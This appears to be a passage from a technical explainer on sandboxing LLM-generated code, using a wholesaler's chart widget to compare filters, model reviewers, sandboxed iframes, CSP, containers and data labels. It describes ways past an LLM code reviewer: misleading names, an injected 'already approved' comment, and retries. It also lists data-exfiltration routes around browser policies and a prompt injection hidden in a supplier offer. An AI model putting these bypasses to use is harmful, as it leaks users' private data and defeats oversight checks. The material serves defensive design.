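| Meaningless names and rearranged order | 56.2% | 33.0% | 31.1% |

Removing the meaning from names had almost no effect on the DeepSeek model's accuracy, but misleading names lowered it by 12 percentage points. In JavaScript alone, its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and followed the code.

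This suggests that a model reviewing code has a weakness that a name filter does not. The filter checks only for names on its list and ignores the names the guest gives its own functions. A model reads those names too, and may be more likely to accept a function that sends out prices if it is called `formatAxisLabel`. A rule against strange-looking programs would not catch code with misleading names, because it looks ordinary.

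The models in this study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and predicting an output is not the same task as judging whether a program is safe. The stronger models did much worse when the researchers limited the length of their answers, in the strictest case to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This result may still matter to a host that wants a small model for quick, cheap reviews, because a model with no room to work through the code may lose the ability that made it better than a text search.

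A reviewing model is also open to prompt injection. It receives both the host's instructions and the guest's code as text, so it could be misled by a code comment stating that the program has already been approved. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading comments confused models. The host could delete comments before the review, but not the chart's titles and labels, some of which come from the supplier. Supplier text that can influence the model writing the widget may also influence the model checking it.

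Retries add another danger here because a language model may give different verdicts on the same code. If a reviewer caught a particular widget 95% of the time and its verdicts were independent, the widget would have about a 40% chance of getting through in ten submissions. The host can prevent this by storing the first verdict, or by setting the model to give nearly repeatable answers, as Li and colleagues did. A small change to the widget would still get it a fresh review.

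A reviewer can often read a computed name that a filter misses, but it costs more and takes longer, and nobody can prove that it will catch every harmful program. After NVIDIA's reports, PandasAI's maintainers added such a reviewer and an extension that runs generated code in a container, separate from the application. NVIDIA believes the reviewer can still be bypassed and recommends that developers rely on the container.

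## Running generated code behind a boundary, 2010 to 2026

The container that PandasAI's maintainers added limits which files the generated code can open and which other computers it can contact, whatever functions the code calls. It does not examine the code itself. A container is one kind of isolation boundary, a limit that a browser, operating system or virtual machine enforces from outside the language the code is written in.

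Unlike a name filter, which is meant to keep the guest from getting `fetch`, a boundary makes harmful calls fail even when the guest has `fetch` and every other function in its language. Stinner recommended this approach for Python when he gave up on pysandbox. The wholesaler can set up the boundary in the employee's browser or on a server.

### The chart widget in a sandboxed frame

When Facebook moved outside developers to iframes in 2011, an application could load from its developer's own site and so have its own origin. The wholesaler's widget has no site of its own, because a model has just written it. If the host loaded it from the wholesaler's site in an ordinary iframe, it would share the page's origin and could still read the cookie.

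HTML's `sandbox` attribute solves this problem. Web Platform DX's *Sandboxed iframes* dates its arrival to 2010 in Chrome and Safari and 2012 in Firefox. On its own, the attribute switches off scripts, forms, pop-up windows and several other features, and the host can restore most of them with keywords. A chart needs only scripts:

```html
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts"
        src="https://widgets.example.net/chart-1"></iframe>
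```

WHATWG's *The iframe element*, the part of the HTML standard that defines the attribute, requires browsers to give such a frame a unique opaque origin. WHATWG's *Loading web pages* describes this as an internal value that a browser can only compare with other origins. No web address produces the same value, so the browser treats the widget as having a different origin from every other page, including the wholesaler's.

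The widget's address is on a separate domain because someone might open it directly, without the frame around it. The server can guard against this by sending a Content Security Policy with the widget:

```http
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none';
  script-src 'unsafe-inline'; sandbox allow-scripts
```

The first directive, `default-src 'none'`, stops the widget from loading images, fonts or other files and from sending requests, unless another directive permits it. The second lets the browser run scripts written in the widget's own page. It is labelled unsafe because on an ordinary site it would also let an attacker's inserted script run, but here the host wants to run an untrusted script. The policy omits the keyword `'unsafe-eval'`, so the browser refuses to run text as code through `eval` or `Function`.

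The last directive repeats the restrictions of the `sandbox` attribute, so they apply even if someone opens the widget directly. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* notes that a site can set this directive only in a header the server sends, not in a tag inside the page.

With these settings, the browser responds to the widget as follows:

| What the widget tries | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| Read `document.cookie` | Raises an error, because the widget's document has an opaque origin |
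| Read `parent.document.cookie` | Raises an error, because the host page has a different origin |
| Send the prices with `fetch` | Blocks the request under `default-src` |
| Load an image whose address contains the prices | Blocks the image under `default-src` |
| Submit a form containing the prices | Does nothing, because the sandbox has disabled forms |

Program 3 now fails the same way as program 1, because the browser blocks the request itself. Reading the cookie as `document["coo" + "kie"]` causes the same error as writing the name in full.

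The policy also covers functions the wholesaler may never have heard of. If a site doesn't set `connect-src`, the browser uses `default-src` instead. MDN shows `connect-src` blocking `fetch`, `XMLHttpRequest`, WebSockets, `EventSource`, `sendBeacon`, and the notices a link can send when clicked. Of these, the wholesaler's four-name filter covers only `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`.

Adding the `allow-same-origin` keyword can undo much of this, because the sandboxed page keeps its real origin and, as web.dev's *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames* explains, its access to that origin's data. A developer might add the keyword because a chart library fails when it cannot save its settings. If the widget came from the wholesaler's own domain, it could then remove the `sandbox` attribute from its frame and reload itself without restrictions. WHATWG warns against this combination, and the separate domain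 protects the wholesaler if someone adds the keyword anyway.

### Traffic that the policy misses

The sandbox stops the widget from navigating the host page, but not from navigating its own frame. The widget could put the prices in a URL that points to a stranger's server, then load it. The employee would see the chart disappear, but the server would already have received the prices.

Content Security Policy was going to include a directive for this, `navigate-to`. CentralCSP's *navigate-to*, which is vendor documentation, reports that the working group removed the directive in September 2022 because the group could not agree on how to handle redirects and navigation to other origins. No browser had released it. The wholesaler can list the permitted frame addresses in its own page's policy with the `frame-src` directive, but it should test whether each browser also applies that list when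 a frame navigates itself.

WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, is another gap. Browsers check the policy in the procedure that handles ordinary web requests, and WebRTC connections bypass that procedure. The current draft of the policy standard has a `webrtc` directive that a site can set to "block". Mozilla's *Implement CSP 'webrtc' directive*, an entry in Firefox's bug tracker, lists the work as low priority with no developer assigned. CentralCSP's *webrtc* says that criminals used this gap in 2026 to steal payment card details from a site whose policy restricted `connect-src`.

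A page can also ask the browser to look up a domain name in advance to speed up a later visit. The lookup may reach the domain owner's name server. If a widget puts a price in the first part of the name, the owner can read it even though the browser never connects to the site.

A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker pointed out that preventing exfiltration (sending data out without permission) was never a stated goal of Content Security Policy, and that some routes would remain open in every browser. A developer from Peergos, which wants to run untrusted applications on its users' private files, replied that Peergos knew of only two ways for data to escape its own design, advance lookups and WebRTC. W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), describes a mechanism for controlling what a page can fetch or execute. The wholesaler would therefore be relying on the policy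 for something its designers had not promised. AngularJS's users made the same mistake with its sandbox, though Content Security Policy does stop most of the traffic.

### One list for every connection

Browser developers have begun to build a control meant to stop data leaking through any type of connection. In *Connection Allowlists*, a proposal he edits for Google, West argues that Content Security Policy draws too many distinctions between types of request for this purpose, because a leak through a font request is as bad as a leak through a script. The proposal replaces those distinctions with a single list of permitted addresses, and the browser checks every connection against it.

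A site can list addresses by pattern, including all or part of a path. The chart widget needs no connections, so its server can send an empty list:

```http
Connection-Allowlist: ()
```

Under the draft's rules, the browser skips any address pattern it can't understand, so a misspelled address makes it block too much, and somebody will notice. But if the developer leaves out the brackets, the browser finds no list and applies no restriction. This is the kind of silent failure that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975, though Chrome reports such errors in its developer tools.

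Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) lists generated code as one of the main uses for connection allowlists, because such code can get past an application's own checks. Google began a public trial of the feature in Chrome 148 and released it on 25 August 2026, according to Google's *Chrome 152* (2026).

It is less clear whether the feature already covers WebRTC. In March, Chrome's developers announced in *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026) that the trial would begin with ordinary requests, navigation, redirects and advance lookups, with WebRTC and WebSockets to follow. Google's April description of the trial included WebRTC, but Google's release notes do not list the kinds of connection covered, and West's draft has only a placeholder for the WebRTC rules. The wholesaler can settle this for its own page by testing it. In March neither Firefox's nor Safari's developers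 had said whether they would adopt the feature, so the header may not protect employees using those browsers.

The allowlist also applies to only one page at a time. If a script can reach another page of the same origin that has a looser list, it can send data through that page. West recommends sandboxing the page, which gives it an opaque origin that no other page shares. His proposal doesn't cover messages between pages, so a widget could still pass prices to any other page that would forward them.

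Many developers write a frame's content directly in the iframe's `srcdoc` attribute, so the frame has no server response of its own to carry a header. Maslen's *Intent to Prototype*, a proposal from Microsoft, would let the host put the allowlist in a `connectionAllowlist` attribute on the iframe. Any frames and background scripts inside the iframe would inherit the restriction, and could make it stricter but not looser. The browser would load a page from another site in the iframe only if that page opted in to the restriction.

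### Python in the browser

The wholesaler might prefer Python, since many data libraries exist only in that language. NVIDIA proposes running it in the browser with Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The server sends the user a web page containing Pyodide and the model's code. The user's browser, rather than the server, then loads the interpreter, installs the chart library Plotly and runs the code to draw the chart.

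NVIDIA expects malicious code either to fail because it needs a module that Pyodide lacks, such as one for controlling attack software, or to run in the browser, which keeps it away from the server and other users. The first outcome depends partly on luck, because Pyodide can install many packages from the internet, including Plotly.

A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions its host passes to it, like the widget that received `drawBar` and `getPrice`. But Pyodide passes in many functions, including ones that let Python code use the page's JavaScript objects, so a Python chart running in the wholesaler's own page could read the login cookie. NVIDIA's design protects the server, but the wholesaler also has to protect the page by putting Pyodide in a sandboxed frame. The frame's policy has to allow it to run WebAssembly and download the interpreter and its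 packages, preferably from the wholesaler's own server.

NVIDIA claims that running the code in the user's browser is lighter than using containers or virtual machines, but it gives no measurements. This approach saves the company the cost of running the code, though each browser has to download a Python interpreter before it can draw the first chart.

### Containers and virtual machines

Some programs have to run on a server, for example because they need more data than the company wants to send to a browser. A container gives such a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the server's kernel, the central part of the operating system. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but a kernel flaw or careless settings can let a program escape. *SandboxEval*, a test suite for such environments, cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran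 with elevated privileges.

gVisor reduces what containers share by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. This slows down programs that often read files or use the network. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own and shares only the hardware and the software that divides that hardware among virtual machines. NVIDIA considers even Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, demanding in computing resources and engineering work.

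In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 short Python programs by hand to test whether an environment's settings work as intended. Each program tries one thing that untrusted code might do, from reading the time zone to shutting down the computer. The researchers also asked three small Code Llama models to write such programs. The models, including the one trained for safer use, produced syntactically valid code for every harmful action, but most of it needed repairs before it would run, so the researchers used only their own tests.

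The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff puts untrusted code in its own container under gVisor, without administrator rights, and limits its running time and resources. It also blocks all network traffic except what the container management system needs. In case Dyff was misconfigured, the researchers used harmless substitutes for the riskier actions. For example, instead of changing a file, they checked whether a program had permission to change it.

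| What the tests tried | Number of tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system | 10 | Seven succeeded, including reading environment variables |
| Explore folders | 6 | Files in the container were visible |
| Read the owners and permissions of files | 3 | All succeeded |
| Change files and permissions | 17 | Code could write only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
| Contact other computers | 8 | All failed |
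| Damage or overload the system | 7 | All failed |

The most useful discovery was that the environment variables, the settings a server passes to the programs it runs, included keys and internal network addresses. The researchers reviewed whether the container needed them. When they ran the communication tests directly on a research laptop, every test succeeded, and so did the attempt to shut the computer down. A developer who tries out generated code on a laptop may therefore have no protection.

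The 51 tests include no attempt to exploit a flaw in gVisor or Linux. The results show that Dyff's settings worked, apart from the exposed variables, but they give little evidence of how hard it would be to break out. The tests also covered only one platform.

Blocking the network doesn't make keys exposed in the container harmless, because a chart program can write a key in the chart's title, and the server will deliver the chart to whoever asked for it. The host should therefore keep secrets out of the container.

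A sandbox should give each user a fresh container, because its outer boundary doesn't protect users who share it from one another. Rabin and colleagues cite an examination of OpenAI's GPT systems in which code in one session could open files that someone had uploaded in another.

### Messages in place of shared objects

A widget behind a complete boundary could not receive prices, so the host has to leave an opening. *SafeJS* (Cassou, Ducasse and Petton, 2013) describes an early design for a narrow opening. Like FBJS and ADsafe, it was meant for pages that contain third-party scripts, but unlike them it does not check or rewrite those scripts.

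SafeJS runs each script in a web worker, a background program that cannot access the page directly. The worker receives a copy of one part of the page, and the script can change that copy freely. SafeJS turns each change into text and sends it to the page, where trusted code checks it against a policy. If the policy permits the change, the trusted code applies it to the real page; otherwise, it ignores the change or stops the worker. The host could also stop a worker that runs for too long, including one caught in the endless loop that capabilities alone could not prevent.

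The paper reports no attacks against SafeJS and no measurements of its speed. Workers can send network requests, so SafeJS controls what a script does to the page but not where it sends the data it has received. The wholesaler would still need the sandboxed frame and its policy.

In that frame, the widget can ask for prices by sending messages with `postMessage`, the browser's function for communication between pages. The host answers them:

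```js
addEventListener("message", (event) => {
  if (event.source !== frame.contentWindow) return;
  const price = prices.get(event.data);
  if (price !== undefined) {
    frame.contentWindow.postMessage([event.data, price], "*");
  }
});
```

The second line checks which frame sent the message. Checking the origin would not work, because every sandboxed frame has an opaque origin, which appears as "null". For the same reason, the host can't specify the recipient's origin when it replies and has to use `"*"`, which means any origin. If the widget navigates its frame to a stranger's page, that page can request prices too, which is another reason to restrict which addresses the frame can load.

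This does the same job as the `getPrice` function in the capability design, but host and guest no longer share any objects. The browser copies the contents of each message and rejects any message that contains a function. The widget therefore can't send an object whose `toString` method returns different values on different calls, the trick that got past both FBJS and ADsafe. It also can't replace a method on the host's lists, because its own lists get their methods from a separate set of built-in objects. But each price arrives a moment later, so the widget has to wait for it, and the developer has to explain this to the model in the prompt.

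A host can give generated code access to other services in the same way. Suppose a widget is allowed to reload prices from a supplier's server that requires a password. The widget sends the message "reload", and the host makes the request with the password and returns the new prices. The generated code never has the password or a network connection.

### Labels that follow the data

A narrow interface doesn't always help when a program needs several functions that are dangerous in combination. Suppose an employee asks for a program that replies to a supplier's offer. It has to read the offer, look up prices and send an email. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the offer, and the model writes this:

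```js
const offer = readOffer();
const price = getPrice("Mar");
const text = offer.summary + " " + price;
sendMail(offer.replyTo, text);
```

The host has granted all three functions, and the program uses each as intended. Yet it tells the supplier what the wholesaler pays.

An interpreter can prevent this by attaching a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The label on `price` allows only staff to read the price. When the program joins the price to other text, the interpreter gives the result the restrictions of both parts. Before running `sendMail`, it checks the text's label against the address and refuses to send the message because the supplier is not on the staff. It would let the same program send the text to a colleague.

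Each of these labels restricts where one value may go, whichever functions the program holds. An object reference in a capability design instead grants an ability, so a program that holds a reference to `sendMail` can send mail. Respelling a name affects neither labels nor references. A price, for example, keeps its label whatever the program calls the variable.

Labels can also miss indirect leaks. Suppose a program writes "high" if the price is above 400 and "low" otherwise. An interpreter that tracks only copied values leaves both words unrestricted because neither contains the price, yet repeated tests with different thresholds can reveal the exact figure. The interpreter can also label everything the program does after testing a price, but it will then refuse more harmless messages. Someone also has to decide who may read each piece of data, which in a large company is probably harder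 than writing the interpreter.

### What can still go wrong

Guest code can misuse the access its host has granted, even behind a boundary. For example, a chart widget whose supplier wants its bars drawn slightly too short can still draw them that way, because doing so sends nothing out and breaks no rule.

Data can also leave through a permitted destination. Suppose the wholesaler allows widgets to contact its own server to reload prices, and the same server accepts product reviews that anyone can read. A widget could post the prices as a review, and the browser would allow the request because the server's address is on the list. Permitting only the path that returns prices would prevent this, but somebody has to know which paths the server offers and what each one does.

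Finally, the boundary can have flaws. A frame created with `srcdoc` should inherit the host page's Content Security Policy. Moppert (2017) records a fault in Firefox that dropped the policy if the frame also had the stricter form of sandboxing, a `sandbox` attribute without `allow-same-origin`.

Such flaws don't make a boundary equivalent to a name filter. In pysandbox, guest code that reached the unrestricted `open` could read the server's files. In a well-configured container, the same code would reach only the container's files, and would need a second flaw, in the kernel or gVisor, to go further. A host can also combine the approaches, since each leaves a different risk:

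| Approach | What it inspects | Effect of respelling a name | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Names in the program's text or syntax tree | Often gets the program through | Names and spellings that the filter does not recognise |
| Safe subset | The program's syntax, and computed names as it runs | None, if every access goes through a check | A missing check, or a dangerous method added by the page |
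| Capability interface | The objects and functions that the host grants | None, because a name alone gives no access | Misuse of a grant, or an object that leads further than intended |
| Isolation boundary | Connections, file access and messages that cross it | None, because the action is the same | Permitted destinations, uncovered traffic and flaws in the boundary |
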